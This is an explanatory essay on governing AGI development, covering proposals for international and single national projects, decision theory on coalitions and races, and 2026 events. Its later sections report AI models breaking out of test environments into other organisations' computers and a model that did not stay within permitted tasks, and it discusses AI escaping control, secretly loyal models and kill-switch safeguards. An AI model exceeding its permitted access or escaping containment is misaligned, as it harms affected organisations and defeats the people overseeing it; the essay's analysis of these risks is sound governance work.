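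Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, because including it might make China less willing to join later. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI but would own the resulting models.

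The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would require members to get permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ calculations. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 processors running at 40% of top speed would take more than nine months to do that many calculations. Even countries that didn't join would receive a share of the profits and access to some of the models if they stayed within the limit. Any country that broke it would lose all trade in AI and AI-made products.

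The United States would own 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, leaving 23% for sale. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting limits on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could block them.

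Without the requirement for founders' consent, the United States might be able to make even the major decisions alone. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 shares, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The draft treaty includes the two-thirds vote but not the founders' consent, so it could give the United States this power if votes were counted as a share of the voting stock.

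Other safeguards are meant to prevent a repeat of 1946. Half of the project's computers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. These safeguards can't be considered reliable.

A data centre generally has to decrypt a model to run it, and soldiers who controlled the building might be able to disconnect the switch. A footnote suggests that each founder could instead own, and be able to destroy, some of the processors.

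Forethought gives several reasons why Washington might accept these limits. Washington would share the cost, recruit foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. If it refused, the Netherlands could threaten to withhold lithography machines, and other countries could threaten to ban their citizens from working on American projects. Such measures would take effect slowly, because a laboratory keeps the processors it already has. The allies would have to make these threats early, because they would have little influence on a project that expected to reach superintelligence within months.

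Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the voting rules might matter so much. If AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone having planned it. A private company is the least likely to become one, since its own government could take it over first. A coalition of governments would face fewer strong opponents than one country would. Adding members therefore makes it easier for the project to dominate everyone outside it, though harder for one leader to become a dictator. The note recommends fixing each country's votes, because a state that could create digital citizens might otherwise multiply its electorate. It also recommends an interim arrangement that members must renegotiate later.

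Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) also includes two less ambitious ideas. An international project could restrict only the most dangerous AI abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and leave companies free to develop others. Alternatively, the United States could pause frontier development for a month once AI passed agreed thresholds, and call other countries together to draft treaties. A month seems very short for this, given that Intelsat's interim agreements took about two years to negotiate.

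One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* doubted that a multinational project could stop its technology from spreading. Of the Soviet spies at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs is an obvious example because he came through Britain, though Theodore Hall was American. The 2026 plan's author has also become more hesitant. He now expects a less dramatic acceleration from software alone, and thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe.

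### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson compare having a single Western project, which in practice means an American one, with having several. They consider racing, theft and the concentration of power.

A single project would have no Western competitors, so it could spend more time on safety. But regulators could also slow several companies down, and competitors have reasons to expose faults in each other's systems. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American chips might lengthen the lead and leave time for a pause, but it might also create a slow bureaucracy, or prompt China to pool its own chips, steal more or blockade Taiwan.

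A single AI project would have fewer security systems to defend than several projects would, and more help from the government. It would also be a more tempting target, and more people might be able to leak its secrets. A crash programme that replaced three laboratories of 100 employees each might employ 1,000. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a single project's model weights would be harder to steal, but that China would put more effort into stealing them.

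They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power and make a coup easier. It would face no rival with the expertise to notice wrongdoing, such as secretly training an AI to be loyal to a few people. It would also have less reason to sell its best models to the public, and it would work more closely with the president. They tentatively conclude that centralising is probably bad overall, but they stress that this is very unclear and that how well a project is designed matters more than how many there are.

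Critics have replied that every additional project is another chance of disaster. If each has an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escapes control, one project carries a 5% risk and five carry a 23% risk. The 23% is too high if the five projects use similar methods, since they would then tend to succeed or fail together. Davidson answered that one responsible laboratory could also help all the others, for instance by finding a reliable way to make AI safe or by proving that the usual methods are dangerous. He thought this benefit outweighed the added risk for now, but that the balance could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons.

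The same arithmetic applies to theft. A spy with a 50% chance against one project might have only a 33% chance against each of three, but would have a 70% chance of getting into at least one. Hadshar and Davidson answer that the US government could probably protect between two and five projects well enough. That may be true, but it assumes the government would make the companies accept its protection.

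Others think a slow, bureaucratic project would help by giving safety researchers more time. Davidson later said he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six. That seems sensible, since adding a second project provides most of the scrutiny, and adding more after that mainly increases the pressure to race.

### What governments have done

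In November 2025 President Trump ordered the US Energy Department to begin the Genesis Mission, comparing its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The mission combines the national laboratories' data and supercomputers to speed up scientific research with AI. Companies contribute technology but continue to train their own models. The same month, the European Commission launched RAISE, a pilot for AI in science partly inspired by CERN. It has about €107 million, which would not pay for a frontier AI laboratory.

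On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The companies promised to police themselves through internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but it has no legal force. Each company still decides what to build and whom to sell it to, so the accord does not create a single project. It isn't much of a coalition either, since the companies agreed on how to supervise their own work but not to make decisions together.

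On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and it reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not be a research laboratory. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* says its job is to coordinate the federal response and that the government isn't presenting it as a conventional regulator. The force therefore does not build AI or direct the companies that do.

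The force could still lead to a national project. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", which is the usual argument for one. An international project that includes China looks much less likely, since Trump said in September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI. Washington may decide that it doesn't need to own a laboratory, because it already controls who may buy the best chips and can influence the companies through contracts and informal requests. The force has 120 days to recommend a role for the federal government, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

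## How well large coalitions decide

If the companies that signed the White House accord had to decide something together, such as whether to train a riskier model, the outcome would depend on how good their opinions were and how they combined them. They could vote, give every member a veto, or let each member act alone, as they do now.

Suppose a coalition chooses between two options by majority vote, each member is right 60% of the time, and the members' mistakes are independent. A coalition of 11 then makes the right decision about 75% of the time, and a coalition of 101 about 98%. The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result, now known as the jury theorem, in 1785. If each member is right less than half the time, larger coalitions do worse. At 40%, a coalition of 11 is right about 25% of the time and a coalition of 101 about 2%.

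If every member has a veto, good plans often fail. Assuming members decide independently, ten who each have a 90% chance of approving a good plan will all approve it only 35% of the time. If nobody needs permission and each of the ten has a 5% chance of taking a reckless step, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them will take it.

The table compares these rules for eleven members who each judge a plan correctly 80% of the time, again independently.

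| Who decides | Chance that a good plan goes ahead | Chance that a bad plan goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 80% | 20% |
| A majority | 99% | 1% |
| All members, each with a veto | 9% | About 1 in 50 million |
| Each member separately, and one is enough | Almost 100% | 91% |

A single project is like the first row, a coalition whose votes bind its members is like the second, and the AI industry of 2026 is mostly like the last. On these numbers, a single project is much safer than eleven separate companies, but a voting coalition is better than either. The differences disappear if all the members make the same mistakes, because every rule then gives the same result as one member alone.

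### What groups are good at

In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton described how a crowd accurately estimated the weight of an ox. Visitors to a livestock fair in Plymouth had paid to guess how much the ox would weigh after slaughter, and Galton collected 787 legible tickets. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, less than 1% above the true figure of 1,198. Crowds do well at this kind of task because some people guess too high, others too low, and nobody has a reason to guess wrongly on purpose.

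The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page claimed in 2004 that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. They simulated searchers looking for the highest number on a circle of 2,000 random numbers. Each searcher had three step lengths, such as 3, 7 and 11. It checked the numbers that many places ahead, moved if it found a higher one, and stopped when none of its steps helped. In a team, the next searcher carried on from where the last one stopped. Teams of ten randomly chosen searchers finished about two points higher, on a scale of 100, than teams of the ten best. The best searchers tended to use similar steps and so got stuck in the same places.

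The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this work in 2014. Hong and Page had also published a theorem, which she thought had almost no content because it assumes that wherever one searcher gets stuck, some other searcher can make progress. The theorem then compares a large random team with what amounts to many copies of the best searcher. She argued that the simulation shows the benefit of adding randomness to a search, which programmers already knew, and has little to do with diversity among people. Her criticism of the theorem seems right, but it is still true that ten experts who all get stuck in the same place are no more useful than one. The model doesn't show how often this happens with real experts.

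Experiments suggest that a group's accuracy depends heavily on when its members talk to each other. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich the same factual questions about Switzerland five times in a row. Some students saw other people's answers between rounds. Their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. In 2018 Joaquin Navajas and colleagues published better results from a live audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires. People first answered questions alone, then discussed some of them in groups of five and agreed on joint answers. The average of four joint answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. Each group could correct its members' mistakes, and because the groups didn't hear each other, the whole audience didn't settle on the same wrong answer.

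Discussion works less well when each member knows something the others don't. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student president. When everyone had read the full descriptions, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When each student had read about only some of that candidate's strengths, no more than about a quarter did, although the four together had all the information. In later experiments, groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew. AI companies would have the same difficulty, since each knows more than the others about its own models' failures and has commercial reasons not to share what it knows.

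### Shared error and diluted responsibility

Averaging removes independent errors but leaves shared ones. If any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.2, an average of *n* estimates is only as accurate as an average of *n*/(1 + 0.2(*n* − 1)) independent ones. Eleven members are then equivalent to 3.7 independent ones, and 101 members to 4.8. Adding more members never raises this number above five. AI developers read the same papers, hire each other's staff and use the same tests, so the correlation between their errors is probably higher than 0.2.

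The jury theorem also assumes that all voters want the same thing. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that competing teams may take money and staff away from safety even when each understands the danger. A vote among such teams would partly reflect what they stood to gain.

In a large group, people may also leave a problem to somebody else. The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published the standard experiment in 1968. Students talking over an intercom heard another student apparently have a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five real listeners had each acted with that 31% probability, independently, the chance that at least one of them helped would have been 84%, about the same as for one person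 who thought they were the only listener.

### The unilateralist's curse

Acting separately can go wrong even when everyone means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which actors all want what is best for everybody but disagree about whether some step would be good. Each actor estimates the step's value and acts if the estimate is positive. If any one of them can take the step alone, the most optimistic actor in effect decides for all.

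In their model, each actor's estimate equals the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, a single actor has a 16% chance of mistaking the step for a good one. The chance that at least one actor takes it is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. Their clearest real example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so, and it took only one person who thought a few rabbits would do little harm. A less clear case is the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an enormous explosion. He kept this to himself until war broke out, then told colleagues because he feared that Germany would build a bomb, and this set off Britain's bomb project.

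Vetoes cause the same problem in reverse, since the member most pessimistic about a proposal can block it. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, and some of their vetoes may reflect an honest misjudgement of what would help.

Bostrom and colleagues suggested several remedies. The actors can share what they know, although sharing a dangerous discovery may itself cause the harm. Each can also demand better evidence before acting. If the values of possible steps vary about as much as the errors in estimating them, two actors should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four should each wait for one above 1. The actors can also keep their own opinions but accept the group's decision. In a simulation with five actors, a majority vote did almost as well as knowing the true value.

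Even letting the tallest member decide removed much of the loss, because it reduced the number of people who could make the mistake. A single project works in roughly the same way, removing the extra risk from having many actors but not the risk that its own leader makes a mistake.

Scientists have occasionally agreed to pause their research. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop combining DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the safety of doing so. The pause held until attendees of the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975. AI laboratories would find this harder to copy than it looks, partly because of who would get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that a vote among those able to take a step leaves out people who could have developed the ability but thought it a bad idea. For example, a vote among the leading AI companies would exclude everyone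 who considered the technology too dangerous to build.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that acting without permission has historically tended to turn out well. Bostrom and colleagues had already conceded that their principle looks doubtful when applied to the past, since many advances came from people whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. But successes may be easier to remember than failures, and past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that encouraging it was useful. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects more narrowly that the curse affects people who take their own estimates at face value, and that someone who knows he may be the most optimistic of many will be more careful. That is true, but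 people who are good at doubting their own optimism may be less likely to start AI companies.

### Biased leaders and hard problems

Hanson had a similar worry in December 2008, late in his debate with Yudkowsky. He separated the fear that the winners of a race to build AIs or brain emulations will treat the losers badly from the fear that the machines will turn against their makers. Yudkowsky said the second was his main concern. Hanson answered that a project's leaders have fairly strong reasons of their own to avoid this, so the danger comes mainly from the few who most underestimate it. If all project leaders took the problem seriously, he expected them to isolate the machines, test their values, and slow down enough to keep track of them.

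He suggested that prediction markets might help more than arguing with each leader. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if a particular event happens, so a price of 30 cents means traders put its chance at about 30%. A leader who was sure his model was safe would then have to explain why people with money at stake disagreed. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the contracts would have to cover smaller failures, such as whether outside testers will catch a model disobeying its instructions within a year. The market also couldn't stop a leader who ignored the price.

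Yudkowsky agreed that careless leaders were part of the problem but thought that careful ones would fail too. An AI that rewrites itself a billion times has to keep exactly the right goals throughout. He believed that this required mathematics nobody had yet invented, and that tests on an early version would be a poor guide to how a far more capable one would behave in new conditions. Averaging opinions does not help with a problem like this. The average of a hundred engineers' estimates of a bridge's weight might be quite accurate, but averaging their designs won't produce a sound bridge if none of them knows how to build one.

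Groups can still do well at technical problems if members recognise the right answer when they see it. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. Having more teams also means more attempts. If each of ten teams has an independent 5% chance of finding a way to keep AI safe, the chance that at least one finds it is 40%, the same as the chance of a reckless step in the earlier example. This helps only if the team that finds the answer shares it in time and the others can tell that it is correct. Hanson asked why tests on near-human machines would reveal nothing about their later values. If such tests would reveal something, a coalition could agree much more easily on which answer works.

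### Racing to the precipice

The curse comes from honest mistakes, but competition can make teams take risks they know about. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

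A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that the teams end up in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team wants to change while the others keep theirs.

If no team knows its own ability or any other team's, the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero when *µ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both increase the risk. The table gives the risk when *µ* is 2, which means that ability can make twice as much difference as dropping every precaution.

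| What each team knows | 2 teams, full enmity | 5 teams, full enmity | 2 teams, half enmity | 5 teams, half enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge makes matters worse because teams can see when taking risks would help them. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does so to stay in front. The order of the last two rows can reverse. If *µ* is 1 and enmity is half, two teams have a 56% risk when each knows only its own ability and a 42% risk when both know everything.

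More teams can make the race safer. If each team knows only its own ability, *µ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

This model is unsuitable for a fair comparison between one project and several. In the model, a team without rivals has no reason to cut safety, and full safety never fails, so a single project would carry no risk. A real project might take every precaution it could think of and still be wrong about what is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that even people who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about this.

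### Watching each other

The teams in that race choose their safety level once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any time and see each other's changes. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms could advance their AI. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

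Suppose profits grow at 20% a year if both firms race, and safety research moves at half their top speed. If the firms slow down to match it, profits grow at 10%. In the model, both are better off slowing down together if racing carries a risk equivalent to more than 10% a year. This threshold is high because the firms count a disaster only as lost profit. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would slow down at a lower risk.

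Two firms may not cooperate even when both would be better off if they did. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study, in which each firm responds to the current positions. When the risk is high, pacing (holding back) is an equilibrium and racing isn't. In between, both are equilibria, so the same two firms might race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related objection to treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing makes an opponent more likely to race as well.

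Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, since a firm that cheats can build up a longer lead before its rival reacts. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' apparently opposite finding about information. When firms make one choice and can't respond, knowing a rival's strength only tells them how much to gamble, but when they can respond, seeing what a rival does lets them match its restraint or punish its cheating. AI companies release new models every few months and can react to each other, so their situation seems closer to the second case, at least until one company expects its next step to be the last that matters.

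### Forty-three simulated races

Because nobody can run the AI race several times to see how often agreements hold, people act it out in games. In Intelligence Rising, teams, usually of two or three players, play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent. They make deals, steal secrets and invest in research until somebody builds AI as transformative as farming or the steam engine, or the game ends some other way. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

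Only a few of these games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. When one did, the organisers could ask each party in secret whether it was keeping its promise, and usually at least one party with significant research capacity was not. Companies talked to governments about safety but often neglected it themselves. When a team was ready to deploy its final system, the organisers almost always asked whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever chose to. Yet games in which players had paused earlier, before building such a system, often ended better.

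Several teams often finished on the same turn. Each then rolled dice to see whether its AI was safe, and a single failure meant a bad ending for everyone. If each roll succeeds 80% of the time, three teams all succeed only 51% of the time. The organisers concluded that nationalising the companies, especially alongside international agreements, gave the best chance of a good ending. Even then, deception sometimes made the agreement collapse.

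The games are suggestive evidence, not a controlled experiment. The three organisers designed the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and interpreted the results, and they had written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Players who cheat also never face an angry public or regulator after the game ends, so the games may exaggerate how often real companies would break their word. But at least 39 of the games included experts on the subject, so ignorance of the risks doesn't explain why nobody waited.

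### One contractor and four laboratories

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests run by the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular had meant to isolate the models from the internet, but they were connected. Pardesi and Dey (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, quote Irregular as calling Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, also lists OpenAI and Google among the affected companies.

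This was an almost pure case of shared error, because four companies with separate owners and safety teams had relied on one contractor's answer to the same question. If each test environment has a 10% chance of a serious fault, four independent contractors would give all four companies a faulty test one time in 10,000, while a single contractor using the same set-up for everybody would do so one time in ten.

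Using four contractors would have raised the chance of at least one fault from 10% to 34%, which matters if a single escaped model can do serious harm. A shared fault matters more if people rely on the tests to judge whether models in general are safe, because it misleads everyone at once.

The customers also had trouble finding out how far the problem went. Anthropic first found three cases among more than 141,000 test runs. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a much larger search identified four affected evaluations, all built by the same partner. Martin (2026) reported in August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that Irregular had declined to say whether other clients had the same problem. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* recommends that customers demand a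 way to learn later whether a fault affected their own tests. It also warns against confusing these cases with the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from OpenAI's own test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

Having several companies helped with disclosure. Constantin reports that Irregular told all four companies in late July, but they informed the public separately, with Google last. If each company had an independent 50% chance of speaking up quickly, there would be a 94% chance that at least one would. Once Anthropic had spoken, journalists also knew what to ask the others.

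### Separate pauses and a common pace

The failures led OpenAI and Anthropic to stop some of their work. According to Axios, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused riskier training for several weeks. After further incidents in September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models until it had better safeguards. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks in internal tests.

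These decisions count against the most pessimistic accounts. In *The Tragedy of Productivity* (December 2025), Dasdan wrote that voluntary pauses do not happen. No team in Intelligence Rising had ever delayed its final system over safety. Within three months, OpenAI had both paused voluntarily and delayed a system over safety, although its rivals had promised nothing in return.

But the early pauses required little sacrifice. Scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rise by about 14 points a year, so losing two weeks of all progress would set a company back roughly half a point, which is less than the uncertainty in any model's score. OpenAI also faced public embarrassment and possible legal trouble, so we can't tell how much it would have given up for safety alone. Shelving a finished model is stronger evidence, since that meant giving up sales.

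Each company paused for its own reasons and on its own dates, and neither pause bound anyone else. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more coordinated approach in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry-wide agreement on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI laboratory and xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

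By early October, only the first of Amodei's steps, embedded evaluators, had firm commitments, from Anthropic and OpenAI. That may be the right place to start, because evaluators make hidden progress easier to see, and hidden progress makes pacing hard in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down, even though Meta had delayed a model over safety. If a common pace required unanimous consent, he could have blocked it.

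A slowdown may not need every developer to agree at first. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that is behind always develops at full speed, and the leader waits for it or for safety research to catch up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could therefore slow down for a while without Meta or the Chinese laboratories. The arrangement would break down when the followers caught up, unless they then agreed to slow down too. Dasdan, summarising the economist Thomas Schelling, explains that this is harder for larger groups because each member's restraint achieves less while the temptation to cheat stays the same.

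### What one project would have done

Nobody can know how a single Western AI project would have acted in 2026, but it would probably have bought its tests from a few specialists and could easily have hired the same contractor. It would then have discovered the same fault, and no other customer could have revealed it first. A government project could also have classified the whole affair.

A single project combining OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could have paused for longer than OpenAI could alone. Anthropic and Google were only weeks behind OpenAI, but Chinese models were about seven months behind, so a combined project that stopped for three months would probably still have been ahead when it resumed. A single decision to stop would also have covered all the leading American models.

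Whether the project would have used this freedom depends on who ran it. An official who shared Jay Clayton's worry about not being first might have kept training through July and August. A single leader who is right 80% of the time is still wrong one time in five, and no other company's pause would have prompted the leader to reconsider. A majority vote of three board members drawn from the three companies, each right 80% of the time, would be right about 90% of the time if they judged independently. They probably would not have, because all three companies had trusted the same contractor that summer.

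The Manhattan Project is not an encouraging precedent. Rotblat helped start the British work because he feared a German bomb, and he later joined the Americans. He left when he concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but the project continued and tested its first bomb more than two months after Germany surrendered.
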